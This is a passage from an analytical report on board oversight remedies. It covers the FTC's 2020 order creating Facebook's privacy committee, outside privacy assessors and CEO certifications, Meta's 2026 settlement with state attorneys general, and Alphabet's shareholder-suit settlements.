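Kelly praised the order for its precision, and it mostly deserves the praise, but the charter clause cites the wrong section. Clause C describes the new rule as section 4(b) of the relevant article and forbids changes to it. In the exhibit with the actual wording, the new rule is section 4(c), and section 4(b) is a different rule about removal by a simple majority. A judge would almost certainly read the two together and see what the parties meant. Still, this is the most important cross-reference in Part X, and drafters should check cross-references last, after the exhibits are final.

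### How much a two-thirds vote protects

A founder who holds 60% of the votes would need another 6.7 percentage points to reach the two-thirds required to remove a protected director. The other shareholders hold the remaining 40 points, so the founder would have to persuade holders of one in six of those votes.

In general, a founder with a fraction *f* of the votes needs (2/3 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*) of everyone else's. The result changes quickly as the founder's holding grows:

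| Founder's share of votes | Extra points needed | Share of other holders' votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11.7 | 26% |
| 58% | 8.7 | 21% |
| 60% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 61% | 5.7 | 15% |
| 65% | 1.7 | 5% |
| 66.7% or more | 0 | 0% |

In 2019 Zuckerberg controlled "nearly 60%" of the votes, according to Chopra, so he would have needed slightly more than a sixth of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds. By April 2026 his share was about 61%, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on corporate responsibility, so he needs about a seventh of the rest.

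The rule is a little stronger than this suggests because it counts all outstanding shares, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against removal. Attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after its annual meeting in May show the difference. The company's Class B shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's, carry ten votes each and came to about 3.42 billion of a possible 5.62 billion votes. He would have needed about 320 million more to reach two-thirds. That is 15% of all the votes other shareholders held, but 18% of their votes that were present at the meeting.

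Many outside shareholders have tried to reduce Zuckerberg's power, and one proposal at the 2026 meeting again concerned the company's two classes of shares. These investors have little reason to give him the votes he would need to remove an independent director. But they also want profits, and if a director were holding up a lucrative product on privacy grounds, a sixth of them, enough to remove the director, might well side with Zuckerberg. The protection is therefore strongest when Zuckerberg acts against the other shareholders' interests, and weaker in disputes between shareholders and users, which are the kind the FTC was worried about.

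A drafter could set a higher threshold, such as 80%, which would require half of the other votes if the founder held 60%. A better rule would require a majority of the votes that the founder does not control, because a fixed percentage becomes weaker as the founder's share grows. That share can grow without the founder doing anything, for instance when the company buys back ordinary shares.

### How a member can still lose the seat

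The charter clause's two-thirds rule applies when shareholders remove a committee member "solely for reasons related to actions taken in good faith" as part of the committee's work, or when they remove a member for a different reason in order to evade the rule. Because of the word "solely", removing a director partly for committee work and partly for missing board meetings would trigger the rule only if someone could show an intent to evade it. The clause does not require anyone to give reasons for a removal, so in practice the director would have to prove the controlling shareholder's motive.

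A committee member can also lose the seat in ways that have nothing to do with removal by shareholders:

| How a member could go | Who decides | Protection in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the board because of good-faith committee work | Shareholders | Two-thirds of all votes |
| Removed from the board for an unrelated reason | Shareholders | None |
| Taken off the committee but kept on the board | The board | The nominating committee must recommend it |
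| Left off the list of candidates at the next election | The board and its nominating committee | None |
| Defeated at the annual meeting | Shareholders | None |

According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, every director stands for election every year. A director whose term runs out has not been removed, so the two-thirds rule for removals does not apply, and the protection lasts only until the next annual meeting. Zuckerberg can then vote against the director or, if the voting rules make that ineffective, for a rival candidate. He has no need to remove a director mid-term if he can wait a few months, and Chopra pointed out that such removals are very rare anyway.

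The nominating committee's sole power to recommend candidates does not close this gap. The board can nominate only people the committee has recommended, but the order does not require it to nominate all of them. The committee may also decline to recommend a sitting director again without explaining why.

The two-thirds rule protects only members of the privacy committee, so Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace members of the nominating committee, who decide who may sit on the privacy committee. Chopra emphasized this, writing that the controlling shareholder can "essentially pick or vote not to retain" them. The definitions are also circular, because the nominating committee must consist of independent directors, and a director is independent if the nominating committee does not think any relationship would interfere with his or her judgment. The order does not explicitly require directors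 to be independent of Zuckerberg, and the only disqualifying ties it lists are being an executive or employee.

An order that also protected the nominators, or gave protected directors fixed terms of three or four years, would have been much stronger. But it would also have made a lazy or mistaken director harder to remove, and Facebook would have resisted it. The order as written makes it awkward to punish a director quickly and in public. That has some value, because a controlling shareholder who has to wait for the annual meeting may calm down, and the director has time to put objections on the record.

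### What the committee can stop

The committee's strongest powers are over appointments and removals. The company needs its approval to appoint the assessor or the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and cannot remove any of them without a majority vote of the committee. The committee's approval of appointments must be "reasonable", so it cannot keep rejecting candidates until it gets its favourite.

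The privacy committee has no express power to stop a product. A different part of the FTC order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and the review can end in rejection, but Facebook's own staff conduct it. If they approve a product that the committee considers reckless, the committee can question management, complain to the full board, or refuse to let the company dismiss a compliance officer who objected. Zuckerberg can still launch the product after any of these steps.

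The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, wanted a body with authority to review all of Facebook's new products for at least five years. Yet even a committee with a veto would have had trouble deciding when to use it, because the order sets no limit on how much privacy risk is acceptable. It requires the company to identify risks, describe its safeguards and explain which alternatives it rejected. A committee enforcing those requirements could have blocked a launch with missing paperwork, but would have had no agreed standard for blocking one whose paperwork was complete.

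### The majority and the dissenters

Both sides at the FTC thought that Facebook had seriously violated the 2012 order. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, even called the new order exceptional, as Kelley Drye noted. The two sides disagreed on five main points about whether the new order was enough.

FTC chairman Joe Simons called the $5 billion penalty "all the more remarkable given the FTC's limited authority", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019). The previous record for breaking an FTC consent order was the $22.5 million that Google paid in 2012. Chopra thought the penalty should be compared with Facebook's gains from its violations, not with Google's penalty. Google had paid more than five times what the FTC estimated it had gained, but nobody had published an estimate for Facebook.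 Chopra believed Facebook had gained well over $5 billion, so it might have profited even after paying the fine. His comparison is the better one for judging deterrence, but he did not give a figure for Facebook's gains either. Facebook's shares rose when news of the fine leaked, according to MIT Technology Review.

The commissioners disagreed about whether to sue. Noah Phillips, who voted for the settlement, said he was "absolutely certain" that it was better than what the FTC might have won in court. Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. Chopra wanted more investigation first, and a trial if Facebook did not cooperate. He argued that the FTC could recover Facebook's gains under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this section does not allow monetary relief. A case filed in 2019 could easily still have been in progress then, so on this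 issue the majority's caution looks better now than it did in 2019. Chopra also suggested that the Commission could rewrite the 2012 order without Facebook's consent. When it tried to change the 2020 order that way in 2023, Meta disputed its power to do so.

The FTC majority said the new requirements would "alter the way Facebook does business". Chopra thought they let Facebook decide for itself how much data to collect, as long as it wrote down its reasons. He compared this to having carmakers document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of fitting them. His example was Facebook's plan to connect Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The order required the company to describe the plan's risks and any consent it would seek from users, but not to seek consent or reduce the risks. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement Concerning The Federal Trade Commission's Settlement With Facebook*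 (2019) made the same complaint about the whole settlement. Kelley Drye took a middle position, arguing that the reviews forbid nothing but slow launches and force the company to deliberate. That seems about right, and the delay may be a real burden for a company that prides itself on speed.

The majority presented the privacy committee as one of several "overlapping channels of compliance", alongside the assessor, the signed certifications and the FTC's own monitoring. If one channel failed, another might catch the problem. Chopra called the committee "largely powerless", because Zuckerberg could influence who sat on it and its members could not veto anything. He added that it had no buy-in from shareholders. That last claim goes too far, because Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy* (2019) welcomed the committee as something shareholders had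 long proposed. Chopra's other points follow from the text of the order. The majority's answer to them depends on the channels being independent, but the committee approves the assessor and the compliance officers, so a weak committee could weaken those channels too.

The settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from liability for breaking the 2012 order. Chopra wrote that the majority had not cited a single deposition of Zuckerberg or any other officer or director to justify this, while the FTC routinely questions and charges the heads of small companies. He also noted that Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files. If the FTC had named Zuckerberg as a respondent, it could have asked him to promise not to use his votes against members of the privacy committee, either at annual elections or between them. The charter amendment was a narrower substitute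 for that promise.

### Who sits on the committee

The committee's name and duties have changed since 2020. By May 2024 it was the Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, and under Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) it also oversaw compliance in content moderation, the well-being of young users and the development of AI. In June 2025 Meta's board disbanded it along with the audit and risk oversight committee, and gave most of their work to a new audit and privacy committee. The FTC order allows this because it lets the company assign the required duties to an existing committee by amending that committee's charter.

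Merging the privacy and audit committees has some advantages, since audit committees have long experience of dealing with outside assessors and their members expect to be blamed when controls fail. But the same few directors now oversee the company's accounts, tax policy, internal audit, cybersecurity and generative AI as well as its privacy programme. According to Meta, the old privacy committee met three times in 2025 before it closed, and the combined committee met five times in the rest of the year. That satisfies the requirement of four meetings, but doesn't show how much of each meeting was spent on privacy.

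In April 2026 the combined committee had three members. Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey partner and U.S. Treasury official who joined the board in 2020, chaired it. The others were Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, and Tracey Travis, a former chief financial officer of Estée Lauder. Tan and Travis left the board when their terms ended at the annual meeting in May. Meta described this as retirement, and there is no public sign of a dispute over privacy. The two-thirds rule would not have applied to either of them even if there had been one.

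Their replacements were John Arnold, an investor and philanthropist who joined the board in 2024, and Peggy Alford, the chief financial officer of eBay. Arnold also sits on the risk and strategy committee, which reviews Meta's plans for new technology and products. Overseeing both those plans and the company's compliance could make him better informed or less detached.

Alford is well qualified on paper, having been finance chief at several companies. From 2017 to 2019 she was also chief financial officer and head of operations at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation that Zuckerberg founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. She left that job seven years before joining the privacy committee, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it still matters. The order leaves that decision to the nominating committee, which Alford chairs, and which found that she met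 the requirements.

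## Giving the committee information: assessors, auditors and signed certifications

The members of Facebook's privacy committee have other jobs and meet a few times a year, so they know only what others tell them. Microsoft's committee had the same problem and relied on Microsoft's own staff. The 2020 FTC order gave Facebook's committee a second source of information, an outside assessor of the privacy programme. The order also requires the chief executive to sign regular statements to the FTC that the company is complying.

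### One product's route to the committee

If Facebook plans an app that helps teenagers find friends nearby, Part VII of the FTC order says staff must carry out a privacy review before launch. They look at the risks to users' data, the safeguards, and whether the company tells users enough and asks for consent where it needs to. They then record a decision, and may attach conditions to an approval.

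The order treats products for minors as a material risk to privacy, so staff also have to write a Privacy Review Statement. The statement describes the data the app will collect, what users will be told about this, the risks and the safeguards. It must also list any safeguards that staff knew of but did not use, such as collecting less data, with a reason for each. A director would probably learn most from that list, because it records decisions that might later turn out to be mistakes.

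After each quarter, the company's compliance officers collect these statements in a report. They add a summary of the material risks and a list of every privacy decision, including those about low-risk products. The report goes to the chief executive and the assessor, and to the FTC on request. The assessor must have the statements and the list at least 21 days before the committee's quarterly meeting, and the summary at least 14 days before.

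The order doesn't require anyone to send this report to the committee. Instead, management briefs the directors every quarter. The assessor also takes them through the risks it has found, with managers present, and meets the committee privately. If neither management nor the assessor thinks the app is worth mentioning, the directors may never hear of it. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their job, so they can ask for the report, but they have to think to ask. A drafter could fix this by adding the committee to the list of recipients.

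The route is also slow. If staff finished the statement on January 2 and launched the app the next day, the quarterly report could not be complete until the end of March. Under the 21-day rule, the meeting would then take place in late April at the earliest. By then, teenagers would have been using the app for more than three months. Management might raise the app at a meeting in February, but the order does not require the company to consult the committee before a launch.

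Incident reports also bypass the committee. When Facebook confirms that an outside developer has probably misused the data of 500 or more users, it must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. The committee does receive the full written privacy programme once a year, including the risk assessment and the safeguards the company decided against.

### The assessor

Facebook selects and pays the assessor. A senior FTC enforcement official and the committee must both approve the choice, and the committee must also agree to any removal. The company chose Protiviti, a consulting firm, according to Swift (2021) in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) wrote that it had presented "an Assessor candidate" for approval shortly after the order took effect. If Facebook presented only one candidate, the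 committee and the FTC could reject Protiviti but had no other firm to compare it with.

Under Part VIII, the assessor reports on the privacy programme's first six months and then on every two-year period for 20 years. Each report is due within 60 days of the end of the period, and Facebook must send it to the FTC within another ten days. The assessor has to test each of the programme's ten elements, identify any gaps, list the evidence and explain why it is sufficient. No finding may rely "primarily" on what management says, and the assessor must sign a statement confirming this.

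Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and hand over everything relevant, unless it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. This exception could matter a lot, because companies often have lawyers run their most sensitive internal reviews. The assessor cannot cite privilege or trade secrets to withhold its own files from the FTC.

The assessor's formal task covers only the privacy programme. The assessor does not have to check whether Facebook's statements to users are true, although Part I of the order forbids misleading ones. The government said Facebook had broken the 2012 order in three ways, and two of them were misstatements of that kind.

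### What went wrong with earlier assessments

Facebook had an assessor under the 2012 order too, the accounting firm PwC. In 2017 PwC reported that the company's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of the report. By then Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users, and Facebook had known about it since December 2015.

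Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had criticised such assessments before that report came out. In an abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he argued that regulators fall back on monitoring because their fines are too small to matter. France had fined Google €150,000 in 2014, but he thought changing a dominant company's behaviour would take at least nine figures. Hoofnagle (2016) also concluded that the FTC's assessments fell short of what was needed, pointing out that "assessment" is a technical term in accounting for a less intense check than an audit. One of the reports he obtained and criticised was a 2014 assessment of TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras.

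In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, looked at the reports on Google and Facebook and compared what the FTC expected with the "attestations" it was getting. In an attestation, the company asserts that its controls meet a certain standard, and the accountant gives an opinion on that assertion. But the company may have written the standard itself. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that an audit uses criteria fixed in advance, whereas these assessments measured a company against its own. A company that set itself low standards could therefore pass easily.

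Gray urged the FTC to reject vague and self-selected reporting, according to IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits*. Her most drastic proposal was to stop relying on attestations altogether. Failing that, Gizmodo reported, she wanted the FTC to specify what assessors must cover, including a map of how data moves through the company's systems and an analysis of any violations during the period. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum objected to FTC staff calling an assessment an audit in public. The name seems less important than who sets the criteria, and Gray herself classed an attestation as a type of audit.

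PwC could find fault with Facebook under the old rules. Its last report, for 2017 to 2019, found that the company had mismanaged privacy training and had not properly vetted new products, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the FTC had opened an investigation and Congress had questioned Zuckerberg, so it is hard to know whether Facebook's controls had become worse or PwC had become more careful.

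The 2020 order fixes some of these weaknesses:

| Weakness in earlier assessments | What the 2020 order does | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| The company set its own standard | Lists ten elements to test, but lets Facebook design its safeguards | Partly |
| Findings relied on management's word | Bars findings that rely primarily on it | Mostly |
| Reports were vague | Requires the assessor to list the evidence and justify each finding | Yes |
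| Assessors did not analyse violations | Sends incident reports to the assessor, but requires no analysis of breaches of the order | Partly |
| Nobody mapped the flow of data | Does not require a map | No |
| The public saw little | Does not require publication | No |

An assessor can also miss a problem because of how an order defines its terms. Facebook had given phone makers such as Apple and Samsung special access to users' data, in some cases for a decade. It said this was legal because the 2012 order made an exception for "service providers", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The 2020 order still has such an exception, but only for companies that use the data on Facebook's instructions and for no other purpose. An assessor who accepts the company's reading of that exception may never test the sharing that falls under it.

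### The first assessment under the new order

Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021 and was more than 230 pages long. By Facebook's account, the committee met the assessor four times in that period, twice as often as the order requires, and the chair was in touch with it between meetings. Some of the assessor's comments led to immediate changes. Such changes are good for users, but an assessor that helps to improve a programme may later have to assess its own advice.

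The assessor's report praised Facebook's investment and called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive". It also found gaps and weaknesses showing that "substantial additional work is required", as quoted in MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The published parts of Facebook's letter to the FTC mention only "additional work", without the word "substantial". This small omission is a good reason for directors to read the assessor's report and not just management's summary of it.

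Michel Protti, who signed the letter, also wrote the company's public account of the findings, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021). He listed three areas for improvement: making the privacy department more effective as an independent compliance function, documenting risks and controls more consistently, and automating more safeguards. Protti was both the chief privacy officer for products and the designated compliance officer, so he was summarising criticism of his own department. He wrote that the recommendations were to be expected for such a young and complex programme. That may be true, but only the FTC, the Justice Department and the committee had the full report to check it against.

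Outsiders got a version with long deletions, including several paragraphs about the documents Protiviti had reviewed. A Meta spokesman told MLex that the FTC had decided on the deletions with input from Meta and the assessor. The requirement to list evidence therefore helps the regulator and the committee much more than it helps the public. In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it tried to tighten the order.

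### What the chief executive certifies

Part XI of the order requires Facebook to send the FTC a certification, signed by the chief executive and the compliance officers, within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The certification states that the company's privacy programme complies with Part VII "in all material respects" and that the company has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material noncompliance it knows of. A yearly certification makes the same statements about the whole order. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) lists these signatures among the main changes.

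The order then limits what the chief executive has to consider. Zuckerberg "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" his personal knowledge, signed sub-certifications from the staff who run the programme, and a few summary documents. For the quarterly certification, these documents are the summary in the quarterly report and any material issues in the incident reports. For the yearly one, he also reviews the written programme. Neither list includes the assessor's report, so he can sign without reading it. The quarterly certification is due by the committee's first meeting about that quarter, so the directors' questions will usually come too late to affect it.

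The yearly certification covers the whole order, including the ban on misleading users, but the sub-certifications need only cover the privacy programme. For much of the rest of the order, the chief executive may have little to rely on except personal knowledge.

If the FTC found that staff had approved dozens of products without a proper review, it could show that the certification was wrong without proving what anyone knew, because the certification states as fact that the programme complies. But the FTC would have to prove a serious breach of Part VII, which is already a violation, so the false certification would add little. Proving that the company falsely denied knowing about the breach would be harder, because the FTC would need evidence that someone senior enough knew.

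A case against Zuckerberg himself would be harder still. The order describes him as acting "solely in his official capacity", and the certification is the company's. Part XI does not require it to be sworn under penalty of perjury, though the order requires that for some other documents, such as the company's first compliance report. Knowingly and willfully making a false statement to an agency is a federal crime even without an oath, but sub-certifications from the responsible managers would be good evidence that he believed what he signed.

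Zuckerberg loses his best defence if someone has warned him, since personal knowledge is on the list. The FTC would have a fair chance of finding a written warning, because the order requires Facebook to keep for five years any documents that call its compliance into question, and the FTC can demand documents and testimony on 14 days' notice. Unfortunately, these rules also give managers a reason to keep bad news from the chief executive.

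The sub-certifications may do more good than the chief executive's signature. A manager who has to sign for one part of the programme may check it first, or refuse to sign until someone fixes a problem. A stronger clause would require the company to send the sub-certifications to the committee, and require the chief executive to read the assessor's latest report and ask reasonable questions before signing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires more of chief executives in financial reporting. They must certify that they have evaluated certain controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses.

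### Board reports in data-security cases

The FTC was also changing its data-security orders at this time. In 2018 a federal appeals court had struck down the agency's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, as too vague to enforce. The agency told its staff to look for ways to strengthen its orders, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*. Andrew Smith, then the head of its consumer-protection bureau, said in May 2019 that companies should expect more specific terms, according to the law firm WSGR.

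Many of the data-security orders since 2019 also involve the board. They typically require the company to give its directors the written security programme at least once a year, and a senior officer to certify compliance to the FTC. These requirements cost the company very little and make it difficult for directors to say later that nobody told them about the programme, but they do not ensure that directors read it.

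In July 2019, two days before the FTC announced its settlement with Facebook, the credit-reporting company Equifax agreed that its board or a board committee would certify compliance every year. The agreement followed a data breach that affected about 147 million people. This term is tougher than Facebook's, whose privacy committee does not have to certify anything. Directors who have to sign are likely to ask more questions than directors who only receive a document.

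### The states' auditor in 2026

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 52 state, territorial and District of Columbia attorneys general that Instagram and Facebook had harmed children. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and limit how teenagers use the apps. Most of the terms last ten years, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

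Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an outside auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding".

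| | FTC assessor, 2020 | State auditor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Facebook chooses, and the privacy committee and the FTC approve | Meta and the states' committee agree on a firm |
| Subject | The privacy programme | Meta's compliance with the terms protecting teenagers |
| Regular contact | Meets the privacy committee every quarter | Can report to the states' committee directly |
| After a serious finding | Management shows the privacy committee its plan to fix the problem | Meta must draw up a corrective plan |
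| Public access | Redacted copies | States apparently have to keep the reports confidential |

The states have more say over the choice of auditor than the FTC does, because they can propose names as well as reject them. Anyone copying this arrangement should specify who decides if the two sides cannot agree. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others see the auditor as a key part of the settlement, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which won a court order against Meta earlier the same month, did not get comparable means of checking compliance. Microsoft's technical committee likewise gave the states that settled closer access than other states got from a judge.

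Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed independent checks on what Meta says but told Bansal and Hendrix that the public was unlikely to see the data. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, objected more fundamentally. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), he called the deal a "Trojan horse" for self-regulation, with "no real disclosure of harm". He had spent only an hour with the text and said he could see no monitoring of internal data. The auditor does have a right to raw data, but that right is for checking whether Meta has made the agreed changes. An auditor could confirm that every time limit works without finding out whether teenagers are better off. Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences on its apps, which leaves the measurement of harm largely to the company.

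The auditing terms that Bansal and Hendrix describe place duties on Meta as a company but not on its board. To cite the settlement as a precedent for board duties, a drafter would have to find such a duty in the judgment itself. Meta's directors still have their ordinary duty of oversight, but if the auditor writes only to the states and management, six attorney general offices could learn of a material weakness before any independent director does. An order could prevent this by requiring the auditor to copy the board committee on everything it sends the states.

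## Changing a board through a shareholder suit: Alphabet in 2020 and 2025, Meta in 2025

A derivative suit can change how a board works if the directors agree to reforms in a settlement. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has settled two such suits, one in 2020 over payments to executives accused of sexual misconduct and one in 2025 over antitrust violations. Both times, Alphabet agreed to spend large sums on company programmes and rearrange the work of its board's committees, but neither settlement replaced a director. Meta's directors settled a third suit in 2025, a day after their trial began, mainly by agreeing to a payment.

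### From complaint to settlement

In October 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, who developed its Android software, a $90 million exit package in 2014. An internal investigation had concluded that an accusation of sexual misconduct against him was credible. Rubin denied the accusation. A week after the article, Google employees around the world walked out in protest.

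The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Order After Hearing on October 22, 2020* (2020) summarises what the shareholders alleged. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, proposed stock worth $150 million for Rubin during the investigation, and the board's compensation committee approved it only afterwards. None of the stock would vest before July 2015, so Google could have fired Rubin for cause and paid him nothing, but the committee approved the $90 million instead. In 2016 the committee approved up to $45 million for Amit Singhal, the head of search, within a few hours and through one-line emails, after Google had found an accusation of groping against him credible. The suit also covered a bug in Google+, a social network, that exposed the private data of about 497,000 users. Management did not disclose the bug for months, which the shareholders thought had probably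 breached an FTC order against Google. The defendants denied all the allegations.

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records before they sue, and the lead plaintiffs' lawyers read 1,900 pages, including board minutes, before filing their main complaint. Most of the plaintiffs argued that asking the board to sue would be futile, because every director faced liability and Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, controlled the board. AP7, a Swedish pension fund, did ask, and said the board refused. Few shareholders ask, because in Delaware doing so generally concedes that the board can consider the request fairly.

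In April 2019 Alphabet's board referred the claims to a special litigation committee of two outside directors, Roger Ferguson and Ann Mather. Both were defendants in the suit, though Ferguson had joined the board after the payments. The committee and its lawyers reviewed more than 40,000 documents and interviewed 19 people. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers' *Joint Declaration of Francis A. Bottini, Jr. and Julie Goldsmith Reiser* (2020), the committee decided that suing was not in Alphabet's interest but recommended mediation. Judges usually defer to such a committee if its members are independent and its investigation was reasonable, so the plaintiffs could have lost the case before a judge considered its merits.

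A retired judge mediated for three days in early 2020, and the two sides then exchanged offers for months. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated realistic damages for the misconduct claims at $50 million to $65 million, but accepted reforms instead. They negotiated their own fees, of up to $29 million, only after both sides had signed the settlement. Lawyers use this sequence to show that they did not accept weaker reforms in exchange for higher fees, although both sides know from the start that they will negotiate fees later.

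Judge Brian Walsh gave preliminary approval in October 2020. He reasoned that preventing further incidents would be worth more to Alphabet than any damages it was likely to recover. The settlement did not require Rubin, Singhal or the directors who approved the payments to give any money back.

### What the 2020 settlement changed

Only some of the terms concerned the board:

| Term | What it changed |
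|---|---|
| The compensation committee's charter covers harassment, discrimination and retaliation | The board |
| The audit committee becomes the audit and compliance committee, with four extra meetings a year | The board |
| The nominating committee reviews committee members every year and committee chairs every three years | The board |
| A new advisory council of executives and outside experts | Neither: it advises both the board and management |
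| No severance for anyone fired for sexual misconduct or under investigation for it | Company policy, with exceptions going to the board |
| No forced arbitration of harassment, discrimination or retaliation claims at Alphabet's smaller subsidiaries | Company policy |
| Limits on non-disclosure terms in harassment settlements | Company policy |
| $310 million for workplace and education programmes over up to ten years | Company policy |

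Under the new charter, the compensation committee would receive data each year on complaints and how the company had resolved them, and pass the data on to the full board. The committee also had to tell the board what it paid any senior executive found to have committed serious sexual misconduct, and keep doing so for three years. This was a sensible response to the Rubin case. Even the special litigation committee, which defended the payment, said the compensation committee should ideally have known more about the investigation when it approved it.

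The severance rule addressed the original complaint most directly, because Rubin would probably have received no severance under it. Some of the other policy terms mostly confirmed what Google was already doing. Google had ended forced arbitration for its own employees after the walkout, and the settlement extended part of that change to Alphabet's other companies. Google also agreed to "continue" limiting non-disclosure terms so that people who complained of harassment could discuss their experiences.

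The advisory council had three internal members, plus chief executive Sundar Pichai for the first year, and at least three outside experts. Alphabet and the plaintiffs' lawyers jointly chose the first three experts, including Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge. The council met every quarter, and the outside members could meet on their own and hire advisers at Alphabet's expense. Its job was to oversee the reforms, but it was entitled only to aggregated data and could not issue orders. It reported to Pichai and the compensation committee.

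Alphabet's board also kept the right to modify a term if it decided in good faith that the term was against the company's best interests. It first had to take outside legal advice, record its reasons and notify the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the new version had to be narrow and serve the settlement's purposes. A company under an FTC order has to ask the Commission for a change instead. A drafter who wants reforms to last should resist this kind of clause, or at least require a judge to approve each change.

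### After Google dropped its diversity targets

In February 2025 Google told employees it would stop setting targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups. The 2020 settlement had not required hiring targets, so dropping them did not obviously breach it. In July 2025 Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, said the company had nearly finished spending the settlement's $310 million, in five years instead of ten, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). The permitted uses were broad, from computer-science education to support for small businesses, so it is hard to say how much Google would have spent on them without the settlement.

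The settlement required Alphabet to keep the council for at least five years. If the judgment became final soon after the last scheduled hearing, on November 30, 2020, the five years ended around the start of 2026. Alphabet does not seem to have announced whether the council still exists. At the July hearing, Feldman spoke of the council in the past tense and wondered aloud whether he could still use words like "diversity".

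The charter change has lasted better. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) still lists overseeing efforts to keep the workplace free from harassment and retaliation among the compensation committee's duties, and the committee still has "Inclusion" in its name. Keeping a duty in a charter takes little effort, and the board would have to vote to remove it.

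### The antitrust suit and its terms

Two pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, filed the second suit in December 2021. They alleged that Alphabet's directors had ignored repeated warnings that Google was breaking antitrust law in search, advertising technology and its app store. They also sued Page, Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt as controlling shareholders.

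The case then barely moved for three years. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), filed by the plaintiffs' law firm, Scott+Scott, the court kept the suit on hold from April 2022 while government and private antitrust cases against Google went ahead. Meanwhile, Alphabet gave the firm more than a million pages that it had already produced to the Texas attorney general, and later the exhibits from other trials. Google lost at least one trial in each of the three areas. Each loss strengthened the shareholders' case, mostly through the work of other plaintiffs.

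The two sides reached a deal in April 2025, and its terms appear in Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). Alphabet would create a risk and compliance committee of independent directors, which would take over work from the audit and compliance committee. Below the board, a council of senior vice presidents who report to Pichai would meet at least quarterly to set compliance strategy. A steering committee of vice presidents from the product areas and other departments would meet at least six times a year to carry out that strategy. Compliance staff would work with product teams before launches but answer to a central office.

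Alphabet also promised to preserve employees' chat messages when a lawsuit required it. Google's chats had disappeared after 24 hours by default, and the company had let employees decide which ones to keep, even during litigation. At least three courts had criticised this practice. The promise matters for board oversight too, because a committee cannot investigate a warning if the messages containing it have been deleted. Alphabet agreed to spend at least $500 million on compliance over ten years.

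### What $500 million was worth

Judge Rita Lin, who had to approve the deal, at first thought the $500 million looked "pretty good", but then asked what Alphabet already spent on compliance. Alphabet's *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) confirmed that the sum was a minimum, not an addition to existing spending. The company said it could not give a precise figure for comparison because it did not track all its compliance spending centrally.

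At the hearing on July 8, 2025, Lin said that this answer had set off "a lot of alarm bells". She found it hard to believe that Alphabet would commit to $500 million without a reasonable estimate of its current spending. She said that if she had been giving her teenage son a $20 allowance for ten years, he would not put much value on a promise of at least $15.

Feldman said that Alphabet had been centralising its compliance work since 2022 in a project called Regulatory Readiness, which cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. These figures excluded much of the company's other compliance work, such as preventing money laundering through Google Pay. Lin suggested that Alphabet would probably spend far more than $500 million on compliance over the next ten years anyway, and that the new committee was the more important news. Feldman told her she had put it "brilliantly".

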